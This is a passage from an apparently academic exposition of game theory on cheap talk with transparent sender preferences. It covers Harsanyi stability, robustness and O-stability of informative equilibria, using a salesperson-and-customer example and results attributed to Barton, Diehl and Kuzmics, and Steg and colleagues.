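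The news network with two scandals illustrates the theorem. Suppose its payoff from the audience's estimates is wa₁ + a₂ instead of 4a₁ + a₂, where only the network knows w and the audience thinks w is equally likely to be anywhere between 3.9 and 4.1. With the estimates from the original equilibrium, the two reports are equally good for the network when 0.56w + 0.26 = 0.44w + 0.74, which holds only when w is 4. A network with a higher w always plays up the first scandal, and one with a lower w always plays up the second. The audience learns about w, which it doesn't care about, but nothing about the scandals. With a different dividing line, the network would be indifferent at a different value of w, but still at only one.

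The network in the original equilibrium did not randomize, since its report depended only on which side of the line the facts lay. So an equilibrium in pure strategies can fail a test that Harsanyi devised to explain mixed equilibria. This one fails because, as in the deterrence equilibrium of the repeated entry game, a player's strategy responds to something that doesn't affect that player's own payoff.

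### Finitely many actions

When the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions and may mix, Condition (S) can fail. For example, a salesperson who values no sale at 0, a sale of product 1 at 1 and a sale of product 2 at 2 is indifferent between selling product 1 for certain and having an even chance of selling product 2. So is one whose values are 0, 1.1 and 2.2. Barton therefore replaces the condition with the assumption that the sender's payoffs from the various actions have a joint density that does not depend on the state. Any particular tie of this kind then has probability zero.

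Barton's proof works for any number of messages. Let a be an action that the receiver takes with positive probability. We can divide the messages into those that sometimes lead to a and those that never do. If the sender's payoff from a rises while her payoffs from all other actions stay fixed, the best message that can lead to a becomes more valuable and the best of the others stays the same, so they tie for at most one value of that payoff. Because her payoffs have a density, that value has probability zero. Almost every type therefore strictly prefers the same kind of message in every state, so the probability that the sender uses a message that can lead to a is the same in every state.

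The receiver's posteriors after these messages therefore average to his prior. Action a is optimal at each of these posteriors, and an action that is optimal at several beliefs is also optimal at their average. So a is optimal under the prior. Every action the receiver takes is one he could just as well have taken without listening.

Messages can still change the receiver's action if he happens to be indifferent between two actions under the prior. He may then let the sender choose, and her choice will reflect her private taste. He gains nothing from this, and it requires a coincidence in his payoffs, so Barton calls an equilibrium persuasive only if the receiver sometimes takes an action that is not optimal under the prior. The theorem rules out all persuasive equilibria, even when messages cost the sender money, as long as the cost is the same in every state.

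Some distributions of sender payoffs lack a density and permit persuasion, but Barton shows that they are exceptional. Adding a small independent disturbance to any distribution produces one that permits no persuasion, so such distributions lie arbitrarily close to every distribution. For each n, the distributions for which some equilibrium has the receiver take an action that is not optimal under the prior with probability at least 1/n form a closed set, because limits of equilibria are equilibria. This set contains no open region, because distributions that permit no persuasion lie arbitrarily close to each of its members. The distributions that permit persuasion are the union of these sets over all n, so they are negligible in the topological sense.

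### The collapse in the salesperson example

A private disturbance can come from a person's attitude to risk, not just from a whim. Barton remarks that nobody knows this attitude exactly in another person. The best equilibrium of the salesperson example requires the salesperson to be indifferent between a sure commission of 1 and an even chance of a commission of 2. The customer can't be certain that she is, even if he has seen her contract.

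We can scale her payoffs so that no sale is worth 0, the smaller commission is worth v, and the larger one is worth 2. If she is risk-neutral, v is 1, and if she is slightly risk-averse, v is a little higher. Suppose the customer thinks v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.97 and 1.03, in either state.

In the matching game that illustrated Harsanyi's theorem, a small adjustment by the other player was enough to restore the original frequencies. The customer can try the same thing. If he buys product 2 with probability 0.505 after message 2, the message is worth 1.01 to the salesperson. Two thirds of her types have a v below 1.01 and send message 2, and the rest send message 1, which leads to a sure sale of product 1. Message 2 is then exactly as common as it was in the original equilibrium, but the sender no longer uses it in the same states:

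| | Message 2 in state 1 | Message 2 in state 2 | Posterior on state 2 after message 2 | Customer's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v known to be 1** | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | Product 2 or nothing |
| **v private** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Nothing |

The posterior after message 1 is also 1/2, so the customer buys nothing whichever message he hears. The salesperson's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the customer's from 10/3 to 3. The result would be the same if v ranged only a millionth on either side of 1.

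Purification succeeds in the matching game because column cares only about how often row plays T, and row's private disturbance can reproduce any frequency. But the customer cares about how well the messages match the states, and a disturbance that is independent of the state can't reproduce that match.

Other replies by the customer would not help. In any equilibrium where the salesperson sells something, the customer must buy product 1 with some probability r after one message and product 2 with some probability q after another. Only a salesperson with v = 2q/r is indifferent between the two messages.

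### How much uncertainty does it take?

Chakraborty and Harbaugh had already tested their equilibria against uncertainty about the sender, and found two situations in which the sender can still convey information. In one, the sender has fewer possible payoff functions than the state has dimensions. For example, when a network reports on three scandals, the plane dividing the possible states into two messages can be tilted in two independent directions, enough to make two types of network indifferent between the messages at once.

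The other is when one type is very likely. Suppose that v is exactly 1 with probability 0.9, and slightly higher or slightly lower with probability 0.05 each. The unusual types ignore the state, with the high type always sending message 1 and the low type always sending message 2. The ordinary type can compensate by always sending message 2 in state 2 and sending it with probability 0.296, instead of 1/3, in state 1. Including the unusual types, the customer hears message 2 with probability 0.95 in state 2 and 0.317 in state 1, so after message 2 his posterior probability of state 2 is still 3/4. After message 1 it is about 0.07, which is low enough for him to buy product 1.

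This works only if the ordinary type has a probability of at least one half. To sell anything, the salesperson must move the customer's posterior to 1/4 or below with some messages and to 3/4 or above with the others. The total frequency of the messages that encourage buying product 2 must therefore differ between the states by at least 1/2, and only the ordinary type, which is indifferent, sends them more often in one state than in the other.

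Diehl and Kuzmics consider the case of finitely many types. Suppose there are K equally likely types that satisfy Condition (S), and k messages. The messages lead to at most k actions, which form k(k − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair leaves at most one type indifferent. So at least a fraction (K − k(k − 1))/K of the types ignore the state. With 1,000 types and three messages, that is 99.4%. This bound counts each pair of actions twice, and three actions form only three different pairs, so in fact at least 99.7% of the types ignore the state. If the number of types grows while the number of messages stays fixed, each action either becomes vanishingly rare or approaches the one the receiver would take without any message. The theorem is therefore not an artefact of assuming infinitely many types.

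In the salesperson example, three equally likely values of v are enough to prevent communication. At most one of the three types can be indifferent, and that type has probability one third, but communication would require a probability of at least one half.

The old equilibrium survives as an approximate one. If v lies between 0.97 and 1.03, the salesperson loses at most 0.03 by keeping to her original strategy. If she would not abandon an established way of talking for such a small gain, she would go on informing the customer. The theorem thus applies to senders who act on arbitrarily small advantages. But a preference for using words in the customary way, or for telling the truth, makes the sender's payoffs depend on the state. She then no longer has transparent preferences, and the theorem does not apply.

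### Infinitely many messages and shared indifference

Condition (S) is not enough when there are infinitely many messages, because each type can then have her own pair of messages. Diehl and Kuzmics give an example in which the state is uniform between −1 and 1 and the sender's type x is uniform between 1/2 and 1. Type x sends the message "x" if the state is at least 2x − 1, and otherwise sends "0". A receiver who hears "x" knows the state is between 2x − 1 and 1, so his estimate is the midpoint, x. If he hears "0", his estimate is −2/9. The example gives type x a payoff function under which the estimates x and −2/9 are equally good and no other available estimate is better.

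Every type is then willing to follow the strategy, although no two types are indifferent between the same two actions. Each particular message "x" has probability zero, but together these messages make up a quarter of all those sent, and the receiver learns a good deal from them.

A stronger condition excludes such cases. It requires that, for any two disjoint closed sets of actions, the sender has zero probability of being indifferent between her favourite in one and her favourite in the other. The example violates this condition because half of the types are indifferent between −2/9 and their favourite estimate between 1/2 and 3/4. Linear payoffs like the news network's satisfy it. With finitely many actions, Barton's density assumption has the same effect.

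Information can also survive with just two messages if every type of sender is indifferent between the same two replies. Suppose the customer knows that the salesperson is risk-neutral, but not how much she cares about money. Her payoffs are 0 for no sale, c for selling product 1 and 2c for selling product 2, and only she knows c. For every c, a sure sale of product 1 is as good as an even chance of selling product 2, so the original equilibrium survives any amount of uncertainty about c, which affects only the scale of her payoffs. But any independent uncertainty about how she ranks the receiver's replies, however small, destroys this equilibrium too.

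### Perturbations that everyone knows about

In Harsanyi's test, the receiver is unsure of the sender's payoffs. Steg and colleagues instead assume that the receiver knows them and only the analyst is unsure. If the true payoffs still don't depend on the state, the informative equilibria move only slightly. For example, when everyone knows that v is 1.03, the customer buys product 2 with probability 0.515 after message 2, and the rest of the equilibrium stays the same. Perturbations that depend on the state can disrupt these equilibria more.

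An equilibrium is fully robust if, for every sender payoff function close enough to the original, the game with that payoff function has an equilibrium with nearly the same distribution of posteriors and nearly the same sender payoff in each state. Babbling equilibria are always fully robust because they produce only one posterior, so no change in the sender's payoffs can give her a reason to deviate. Steg and colleagues prove that, in games with two states and transparent preferences, every fully robust equilibrium gives the sender the same payoff as some babbling equilibrium.

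The salesperson example shows how the proof works. Leave her payoffs in state 1 unchanged, but in state 2 let her get 1 + ε from selling product 1 and 2 − ε from selling product 2. She now has a slightly greater liking for the unsuitable product in state 2. Suppose message 1 leads to a sale of product 1 with probability r, and message 2 to a sale of product 2 with probability q. Message 1 must lower the posterior on state 2, so she sends it at least sometimes in state 1, and likewise she sends message 2 at least sometimes in state 2. For her to be willing to do so,

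r ≥ 2q

q(2 − ε) ≥ r(1 + ε).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives 0 ≥ ε(q + r), so q and r must both be zero. No equilibrium survives in which she sells anything, even though both players know the new payoffs exactly.

For other games with two states, the proof changes the sender's payoffs in state 2, adding ε for each action optimal only at the lower posterior and subtracting ε for each action optimal only at the higher one. The same addition as before then shows that the receiver can use only actions that are optimal at both posteriors. These are also optimal at the prior, which lies between the posteriors, so babbling can give the sender the same payoff. The failure isn't confined to a few special perturbations, because limits of equilibria are equilibria, and so every game close enough to the perturbed one also lacks an equilibrium near the original.

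Barton's definition of Harsanyi stability also allows constant changes in payoffs, so the informative equilibria in the salesperson example do not meet it even without private information.

### A sender with slight ill will

One perturbation that destroys communication is to make the sender dislike the receiver a little, so that her payoff is her original one minus ε times the receiver's. Barton shows that, for any positive ε, every action the receiver takes in equilibrium is optimal under the prior. The sender may send different messages in different states, but the receiver gains nothing by using them.

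The proof averages the sender's incentive constraints. Let message 1 lead to the posterior μ₁ and the reply p₁, and message 2 to μ₂ and p₂. Write u(p) for the sender's original payoff from a reply p, and R(p, μ) for the receiver's expected payoff from it at the belief μ. In every state where the sender uses message 1, she must like p₁ at least as much as p₂. The posterior μ₁ gives weight only to those states, so the inequality also holds on average over μ₁. The same goes for message 2 and μ₂:

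u(p₁) − εR(p₁, μ₁) ≥ u(p₂) − εR(p₂, μ₁)

u(p₂) − εR(p₂, μ₂) ≥ u(p₁) − εR(p₁, μ₂).

When we add these, the original payoffs cancel, because they do not depend on the state:

[R(p₁, μ₁) − R(p₂, μ₁)] + [R(p₂, μ₂) − R(p₁, μ₂)] ≤ 0.

Neither bracket can be negative, since p₁ and p₂ are the receiver's best replies at μ₁ and μ₂ respectively. Both must therefore be zero, so the receiver would do just as well if he swapped the two replies. This holds for every pair of messages, so each reply he uses is optimal after every message. The posteriors average to the prior, so each reply is also optimal under the prior. The argument works for any number of states or actions.

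In the salesperson example with ε = 0.01, the customer's original replies would give her these payoffs:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| **State 2** | 1.000 | 0.965 |

She would now rather send the wrong message in both states. The customer can't correct this by changing the probability that he buys product 2 after message 2, because she is willing to send message 1 in state 1 only if that probability is at most 0.488, and message 2 in state 2 only if it is at least 0.518.

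Barton compares the result with the impossibility of useful communication in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The salesperson's and customer's interests are far less opposed than that. Both would be better off in the original equilibrium than with no sale, even allowing for her ill will, but she can't resist the small extra satisfaction of misleading him.

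## What do the open-set versions of stability require?

No informative equilibrium survives every small change in the sender's payoffs, because a sender who slightly dislikes the receiver can no longer inform him. A sender who slightly likes the receiver sometimes can, so a more lenient test requires an equilibrium to survive only an open set of changes. A set of changes is open if, whenever it contains one change, it also contains all sufficiently similar ones.

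Steg et al. and Barton each define tests of this kind that change only the sender's payoffs. The states, the prior, the available actions and the receiver's payoffs stay fixed.

### A ball around the game or a ball beside it

Let u be the sender's original payoff function, a list of her payoffs from every action in every state. The outcome of an equilibrium consists of the distribution of the receiver's posteriors and the sender's expected payoff in each state. In these terms, an equilibrium is *fully robust* in Steg and colleagues' sense if it meets this condition:

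For every δ > 0 there is an η > 0 such that every payoff function within η of u has an equilibrium whose outcome is within δ of the original outcome.

The payoff functions that must work fill a ball centred on u. An equilibrium is *robust*, which is a weaker property, if it meets this condition:

For every δ > 0 and every η > 0 there is a payoff function u′ within η of u, and a radius r > 0, such that every payoff function within r of u′ has an equilibrium whose outcome is within δ of the original one.

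The ball now surrounds u′. It may be tiny and need not contain u, but there must be such balls arbitrarily close to u.

In both definitions, the receiver knows the sender's new payoffs exactly, and only the analyst is unsure of them. Steg and colleagues point out that analysts often know for certain only how the sender ranks the receiver's actions. They also prove that neither definition would change if it required exactly the same posteriors instead of similar ones. In the salesperson example, the customer is willing to choose at random between product 2 and nothing only if his posterior on state 2 is exactly 3/4, so a nearby equilibrium must have that posterior too.

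### Directions of change

Barton writes the sender's new payoffs as u + εv, where v gives the direction of the change and ε its size. For example, v could add 1 to the sender's payoff from selling product 2 in state 2 and nothing to her other payoffs. The direction may also depend on the message, so a small cost of lying counts as a perturbation here, although it doesn't in Steg and colleagues' tests. Let O be a nonempty open set of directions. An equilibrium σ is *O-stable* if it meets this condition:

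For every v in O, the games with sender payoffs u + εv have equilibria that converge to σ as ε goes to 0.

The receiver knows both v and ε. The games the test covers form a cone with its tip at the original game. If the open set O contained the direction 0, which leaves payoffs unchanged, it would also contain a small multiple of every other direction. Since ε shrinks, the test would then cover all directions.

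*Harsanyi O-stability* makes the change private. The sender observes a random direction V, and the receiver knows only its distribution:

If a random V always lies in a closed and bounded subset of O and its values in different states are independent, then the games with sender payoffs u + εV have equilibria that converge to σ as ε goes to 0.

If O contains every direction, this is Harsanyi stability.

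| Property | What the receiver knows | Does the set of changes surround the original game? | Order of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully robust** | The sender's exact payoffs | Yes | All nearby games at once |
| **Robust** | The sender's exact payoffs | Not necessarily | The ball around a nearby game can shrink first, and then that game approaches the original |
| **O-stable** | The sender's exact payoffs | Only if O covers all directions | The direction stays fixed while the size goes to 0 |
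| **Harsanyi O-stable** | Only the distribution of her payoffs | Only if O covers all directions | The public change and the private noise go to 0 together |

O-stability is slightly stronger than robustness because it requires a single open set O that works for every tolerance δ, while robustness allows a different open set for each δ.

Barton's 2024 draft uses the terms "O-stable" and "Harsanyi O-stable", while the January 2025 draft uses "O-robust" and "Harsanyi O-robust" for the same ideas. The older names avoid confusion with the weaker property that Steg and colleagues call "robust".

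The test can be harder to pass when a player, and not only the analyst, doesn't know another player's payoffs. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) study a sender who can commit to a rule for sending messages but is unsure of the receiver's preferences. They find that outcomes withstand the player's ignorance exactly when they withstand the analyst's. In cheap talk with transparent preferences, by contrast, a small change to the sender's payoffs that is the same in every state does little harm if the receiver knows about it, but it ends communication if only the sender knows about it.

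When payoff changes are restricted to a suitable set O, however, it makes no difference whether they are private. Barton proves that, for generic receiver payoffs, an equilibrium is O-stable exactly when it is Harsanyi O-stable, provided that no two of its messages lead to the same pure action.

### The simplest case

In the running example, both players get 1 at (T,L) and 0 elsewhere. The payoff changes that make (B,R) a strict equilibrium form a wedge with the original game at its tip. If both players' payoffs can change and O is the set of directions in that wedge, (B,R) is O-stable. It is also robust, because a small ball fits inside the wedge at any distance from the tip.

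Suppose both payoffs at (B,R) rise by 0.01. The equilibrium then survives any further change of less than 0.005 in each payoff, even if the changes are private, because every type of row player still prefers B against R and every type of column player still prefers R against B. But the equilibrium disappears when private changes are as likely to favour T as B, because some of those changes lie outside O.

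### Why the set must be open

If an equilibrium had to survive only one well-chosen perturbation, equilibria that depend on an exact coincidence would count as stable. For example, in the equilibrium that gives the salesperson 1/2, she sends both messages in both states, so she must be indifferent between them in each state.

If selling product 1 becomes worth slightly more to the seller, by the same amount in both states, the customer can restore the seller's indifference by buying product 2 a little more often. Suppose instead that selling product 1 is worth 1.01 in state 1 and 1.02 in state 2. If the customer buys product 1 with probability r after message 1 and product 2 with probability q after message 2, the seller is indifferent between the messages in state 1 when 2q = 1.01r and in state 2 when 2q = 1.02r. Both equations hold only if q and r are zero, so the customer buys nothing.

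In general, this equilibrium survives only if the ratio between the two commissions, each measured relative to her payoff when there is no sale, is exactly the same in both states. The payoff functions that satisfy this condition form a surface with no interior, so the equilibrium is neither robust nor O-stable for any O.

The best equilibrium avoids the problem because the sender never sends message 1 in state 2. She must be indifferent in state 1, and the customer can make her so by adjusting q. In state 2 she only has to prefer message 2, and a strict preference survives further small changes.

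### How much private noise can an equilibrium tolerate?

Suppose the sender's payoffs are u + εv plus private noise, where v is a publicly known leaning that depends on the state. Barton calls an equilibrium strongly stabilized by v if it is O-stable for some O that contains v. There is then a fixed number N such that the equilibrium survives, as ε goes to 0, whenever the noise is smaller than Nε.

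For example, suppose the salesperson gets a bonus of 0.01 for selling product 2 in state 2, where it suits the customer. Her value for selling product 1 is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0.997 and 1.003. The customer can preserve the best equilibrium by buying product 2 with probability 0.4995 after message 2. In state 1, message 2 is worth 0.4995 × 2 = 0.999 to her, so the third of her types who value product 1 at less than 0.999 send message 2. In state 2, it is worth 0.4995 × 2.01 ≈ 1.004, so every type sends it. She therefore sends message 2 as often in each state as in the original equilibrium, and the customer's posteriors don't change. The calculation also works for any smaller bonus if the range of the noise shrinks in proportion.

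If her private value instead ranges from 0.97 to 1.03, the bonus is too small. It makes message 2 worth only about 0.005 more in state 2 than in state 1, which raises its frequency in state 2 by less than nine percentage points. A sale requires a difference of at least fifty points, so the customer buys nothing.

Each type in this failed case likes message 2 slightly more in state 2 than in state 1. But a type who values product 1 at 0.97 likes message 2 more in state 1 than a type who values it at 1.03 does in state 2. The customer can't tell the types apart, so the comparison must hold across types as well. Barton's assumption that V is independent across states ensures this, because every taste possible in one state can then occur with every taste possible in another.

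Weak stabilization requires only that the games with payoffs u + εv have Harsanyi-stable equilibria that converge to the original equilibrium as ε goes to 0. These equilibria survive noise below some positive limit f(ε), but f(ε) may shrink much faster than ε, for example as ε² or even ε¹⁰.

A game from Steg and colleagues shows the difference. We can read it as a salesperson who also offers a cheaper version of product 1 that the customer can't return:

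| Action | Receiver's payoff in state 1 | Receiver's payoff in state 2 | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy nothing** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Product 1, no returns** | 5 | −7 | 1 |
| **Product 1, returnable** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Product 2** | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The two states are equally likely. At a posterior of 1/8 on state 2, the customer is indifferent between the two versions of product 1, and at 3/4 he is indifferent between product 2 and nothing. Suppose message 1 leads to the posterior 1/8, after which he buys the returnable version with probability x and the other version otherwise. Message 2 leads to 3/4, after which he buys product 2 with probability y. The messages give the sender 1 + x and 3y, so she can get any payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. The equilibrium with x = y = 1/2 gives her 1.5.

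Now suppose that in state 2 she gets 3 + ε from selling product 2 and −ε from no sale, which makes message 2 a slightly bigger gamble for her in that state. She sends both messages in both states, so she must be indifferent in both:

1 + x = 3y in state 1

1 + x = 3y + ε(2y − 1) in state 2.

The only solution is x = y = 1/2. The perturbation selects the equilibrium with payoff 1.5, however small ε is.

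A slightly different perturbation selects a different equilibrium. If the sender's loss from no sale in state 2 is 0.8ε instead of ε, then y must be 4/9 and her payoff stays at 4/3 as ε goes to 0, so these equilibria do not converge to the one with payoff 1.5. Every open set of directions contains changes of this kind, so the equilibrium with payoff 1.5 is not O-stable for any O. If the loss differs from ε by only ε², her payoff is within ε of 1.5, and the equilibria converge to that one. It is therefore weakly but not strongly stabilized. To rely on it, an analyst would have to know the sender's slight leaning with an error much smaller than the leaning.

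The same equilibrium is robust in Steg and colleagues' sense. For any tolerance δ, the payoff stays within δ of 1.5 in a narrow enough cone of directions around the original perturbation. A smaller δ requires a narrower cone, and no single cone works for every δ. But every direction close to the original one preserves *some* equilibrium with posteriors 1/8 and 3/4. The family of equilibria with payoffs from 1 to 2 therefore survives as a set, although its individual members do not. The same thing happens in the games that led Kohlberg and Mertens to define stability for sets of equilibria.

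Barton's 2024 draft distinguishes weak stabilization from O-stability by the order in which the private noise and the public leaning vanish. In weak stabilization, the noise vanishes first, while the leaning stays fixed, and then the leaning vanishes. In O-stability, both vanish at the same rate.

Weak stabilization also requires a leaning that makes a message riskier in one state than in another. A dislike of lying can't do this, because it changes a message's value by the same amount whatever the receiver does. If message 2 were worth ε more to the sender in state 2, the two equations would be 1 + x = 3y and 1 + x = 3y + ε, which contradict each other. Some equilibria, such as the salesperson's equilibrium with payoff 1/2, can't be stabilized even weakly. That equilibrium requires an exact ratio of commissions, which any further change would upset.

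### Is the test too easy to pass?

An analyst who can choose the perturbations may be able to justify almost any equilibrium. In ordinary finite games, every pure-strategy equilibrium passes the open-set test if all payoffs can vary, because adding a small bonus at its outcome, as Fudenberg and colleagues do, makes it strict. So (B,R) passes, although three quarters of the perturbation directions eliminate it.

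The test is more selective in cheap talk. A bonus for one combination of message and action would make the message matter for payoffs, so perturbations that preserve cheap talk must reward an action equally whichever message leads to it. The salesperson has informative equilibria with every payoff above 0 and up to 1, but only the best of them is robust or O-stable. More generally, Barton shows that for generic receiver payoffs, only finitely many equilibria are O-stable for at least one O, counting equilibria that give the receiver the same information as one. This holds even though Barton also allows perturbations that depend on the message.

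Selectivity does not show that the favourable perturbations are realistic. In the salesperson example, reversing a direction that preserves the best equilibrium produces one that destroys it. An analyst who considers a direction and its reverse equally likely would therefore give the equilibrium only an even chance of surviving.

O-stability deals with this better than robustness, because it makes the analyst name the set O. Barton starts with a plausible motive, such as sympathy for the receiver, a dislike of lying or costs that vary with the state, and asks whether the equilibrium is O-stable for some O around it. The analyst must then defend the motive with evidence about the sender, and can't pick it to suit the equilibrium. The salesperson's best equilibrium survives slight sympathy but not slight ill will, so whether to expect it depends on which she is likely to feel. Robustness shows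 only that a favourable open set exists, which means the equilibrium is not a coincidence, but the payoffs in that set could be ones that no real sender would have.

Steg and colleagues also reply that their test can't be meaningfully strengthened. If the open set had to contain the original game, the test would become full robustness, and with two states, the only payoffs left would be those the sender could get by babbling. Any test that covers all directions would have the same result.

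This argument still allows some stricter tests. O-stability is stricter than robustness, since it rejects the equilibrium with payoff 1.5, yet it accepts the salesperson's best equilibrium. An analyst can therefore require a single set of directions and tolerance of private noise in proportion to ε, but not survival in every direction.

When the sender's aims do depend on the state, demanding survival under every perturbation of a given kind can be reasonable. Dilmé (2023), in *Robust Information Transmission*, asks which behaviour in Crawford and Sobel's model remains in equilibrium whatever form a small cost of communication takes. Under standard conditions, an outcome passes this test exactly when the receiver takes the largest possible number of different actions and only one message leads to each. The test differs from full robustness because the costs apply to communication and do not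 change the sender's preferences over actions. But the analyst cannot choose a favourable cost, and informative equilibria still pass.

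## Which equilibria pass the open-set tests with two states?

The salesperson's equilibrium with payoff 1/2 fails the open-set tests because the customer has too few ways of mixing his actions to keep her indifferent in both states once her payoffs depend slightly on the state. Steg and colleagues show that, in games with two states and transparent preferences, one can tell whether an equilibrium is robust by counting the receiver's optimal actions.

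### Counting actions and indifferences

With two states, a belief is a single number, the probability of state 2. An equilibrium never needs more than two posteriors, one on each side of the prior. If it has more, the sender can drop all but two and use those in the proportions that average to the prior. The receiver replies to them as before, so the sender gets the same payoff and is still willing to send both messages. If the original equilibrium was robust, so is the two-posterior one.

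A posterior is certain (0 or 1) if the sender sends the message in only one state. She must be indifferent in every state in which she sends both messages. Suppose that an equilibrium gives her more than any babbling equilibrium does. It is robust exactly when enough different actions are optimal for the receiver at one posterior or the other:

| Posteriors | States in which the sender must be indifferent | Optimal actions needed |
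|---|---|---|
| **Both certain** | 0 | 2 |
| **One certain** | 1 | 3 |
| **Neither certain** | 2 | 4 |

*Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023), an early draft of the same work, condenses this into the rule that there must be at least two more optimal actions than indifferences. The rule always holds when both posteriors are certain, because if a single action were best at both, it would also be best at the prior, and babbling would give the sender the same payoff.

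The rule comes from counting equations and unknowns. Each optimal action gives one unknown, the probability that the receiver chooses it after message 1 minus the probability that he chooses it after message 2. These differences must add up to zero, because the probabilities after each message add up to one. In each state where the sender uses both messages, the differences weighted by her payoffs from the actions in that state must also add up to zero, or she would prefer one message to the other.

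Two indifferences and three actions therefore give three equations in three unknowns. Unless the sender's payoffs happen to satisfy some exact relation, the only solution is for every difference to be zero. The receiver then replies to both messages in the same way, and the sender gets no more than she could by babbling. A fourth action adds an unknown but no equation, which makes other solutions possible.

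When the sender's preferences are transparent, her payoffs are the same in both states, so the two indifference equations are identical and three actions are enough for communication. If her payoffs depend on the state in almost any way, the equations differ and no longer have a common solution.

### From the count to an open set of games

The count shows which equilibria cannot be robust. To prove that the others are robust, Steg and colleagues also have to show that the solutions correspond to valid probabilities, lie close to the original replies and exist for an open set of payoffs.

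When one posterior is certain, say the one after message 1, the sender must be indifferent in state 1, but in state 2 she only has to like message 2 at least as much as message 1. The proof uses a short line segment of possible differences, starting at the original ones. There is an open set of state-1 payoffs, each of which makes the sender indifferent somewhere on the segment, and an open set of state-2 payoffs for which she prefers message 2 everywhere on it. Any payoff from one set can be combined with any payoff from the other, so the combinations form an open set of games.

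When neither posterior is certain, both conditions are equations. The implicit function theorem applies only if these equations are independent, but in the original game the two indifference equations are identical. Steg and colleagues therefore use a nearby game with slightly different payoffs in the two states, which makes the equations independent. The theorem then shows that every game in a small ball around this nearby game has a suitable solution. The nearby game can be arbitrarily close to the original but can't be the original itself, which is why the definition of robustness allows the ball to be near the original game without containing it.

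Finally, they show that small changes in the differences require only small changes in the receiver's replies, so the sender's payoffs stay close to the original ones.

### The salesperson's equilibria

Any equilibrium that gives the salesperson a payoff strictly between 0 and 1 has posteriors 1/4 and 3/4. At 1/4, the customer's optimal actions are buying product 1 and buying nothing. At 3/4, they are buying product 2 and buying nothing. That is only three different actions, and the rule requires four, so none of these equilibria is robust. They disappear even if the change in payoffs is so small that she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both states.

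A payoff of 1 is possible with any lower posterior from 0 to 1/4. If the lower posterior is above 0, the rule again requires four actions, but there are only three. If it is 0, three actions are enough. So the only robust equilibria are the one with a lower posterior of 0, which has a payoff of 1, and babbling, which has a payoff of 0.

The best equilibrium survives a payoff change if product 1 is then worth a larger fraction of product 2 in state 1 than in state 2, measuring both values relative to no sale. If the fraction is larger in state 2, the customer never buys anything, as when selling product 1 was worth 1.01 in state 1 and 1.02 in state 2. If we swap these numbers, he can buy product 2 with probability 0.51 after message 2, which makes that message worth 1.02. The salesperson is then indifferent between the messages in state 1 and prefers message 2 in state 2. In the original game,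 the fraction is one half in both states, so the game lies on the boundary between these two cases.

### The game with a fourth action

The second example in Steg and colleagues is the game with a no-returns version of product 1. The salesperson gets 0 if the customer buys nothing, 1 if he buys the no-returns version, 2 if he buys the returnable version and 3 if he buys product 2. The customer prefers the no-returns version if his posterior probability of state 2 is below 1/8, the returnable version between 1/8 and 1/4, buying nothing between 1/4 and 3/4, and product 2 above 3/4.

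| Sender's payoff | Posteriors | Optimal actions at these posteriors | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1/2 (babbling) | Nothing | Yes |
| **Between 0 and 1** | 1/4 and 3/4 | Returnable, nothing, product 2 | No |
| **1** | 0 and 3/4 | No returns, nothing, product 2 | Yes |
| **Above 1, up to 2** | 1/8 and 3/4 | All four | Yes |

The extra action makes an interval of payoffs robust, because the customer now mixes two actions after message 1 and two others after message 2. Equilibria with posteriors 1/4 and 3/4 can also give payoffs from 1 to 2, but they aren't robust, since "nothing" is optimal at both posteriors, leaving only three optimal actions in total.

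### Reading robustness off a graph

Applying the count requires finding the right equilibrium for each payoff, so Steg and colleagues turn the count into a criterion that one can read off a graph. The horizontal axis shows the receiver's belief, and the vertical axis shows the sender's payoff from the receiver's best replies. The graph is flat where one action is best for the receiver and vertical where he is indifferent, because he can then mix. For the original salesperson, the flat parts are at height 1 for beliefs below 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 above 3/4.

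Suppose we want to know whether some robust equilibrium gives the sender a payoff s, where s is more than she gets by babbling but no more than her best equilibrium payoff. We draw a horizontal line at height s and mark the outermost points at which it meets the graph to the left and right of the prior. A robust equilibrium with payoff s exists if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

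- The line meets the graph at a belief of 0 or 1.
- The receiver's set of optimal actions changes somewhere strictly between the two marked beliefs.
- The receiver has at least three optimal actions at one of the marked beliefs.

The marked beliefs are the best candidates because they are as far apart as possible. If neither is certain, the receiver must be indifferent at each, because otherwise the flat step would continue further outwards. So each has at least two optimal actions. If the two beliefs share no optimal action, there are at least four in total, as the rule requires. If they share one, it is also optimal at every belief in between, and the total is only three unless one of the marked beliefs has a third optimal action.

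The criterion is simpler if the receiver is never indifferent among three actions and has a single best action in each state, and the sender values all actions differently. A payoff above babbling is then robust exactly when it is at least as high as the second-lowest step. If only one step were below the line, the line would meet the graph only at the edges of the valley around the prior, and the same action is optimal at both edges. If a second step is at or below the line, the graph must come back down to the line further out, where other actions are optimal. The second-lowest step is at height 1 in both examples, so the robust payoffs above babbling are 1 in the original game and everything from 1 to 2 in the game with four actions.

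More payoffs can be robust if the customer is indifferent between two actions when he is certain of the state. Suppose that in the original game product 2 is worth only 3 to him in state 2, the same as buying nothing. He is then willing to buy it only if he is certain of state 2, so the sender sends message 2 only in that state and has to be indifferent only there. Every payoff from 0 to 1 is robust. If product 2 is worth 3.01 instead, he becomes indifferent at a posterior of about 0.997, and the payoffs strictly between 0 and 1 are not robust.

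### The sender's best payoff is always robust

The main theorem of Steg and colleagues is that, in every game with two states and transparent preferences, some robust equilibrium gives the sender her highest equilibrium payoff. Lipnowski and Ravid had shown how to find this payoff with the quasiconcave envelope. With two states, one fills in every valley in the graph and reads off the height at the prior. If the prior lies in a valley, this height is the lower of the graph's highest point to the left of the prior and its highest point to the right. The sender's highest equilibrium payoff is 1 in the original salesperson game and 2 in the game with four actions.

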